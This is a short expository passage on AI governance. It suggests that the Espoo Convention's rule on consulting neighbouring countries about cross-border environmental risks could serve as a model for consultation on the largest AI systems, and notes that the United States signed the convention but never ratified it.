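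Governments already have one model for consulting foreigners about a risk. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project likely to cause serious environmental damage across a border, such as a nuclear power station, must notify the affected countries and let their public comment before it decides, but those countries cannot veto the project. A similar rule for the largest AI systems would have to treat every country as affected. It would also need the United States to take part, since most of those systems are built there, and the United States signed the Espoo Convention in 1991 but has never ratified it.
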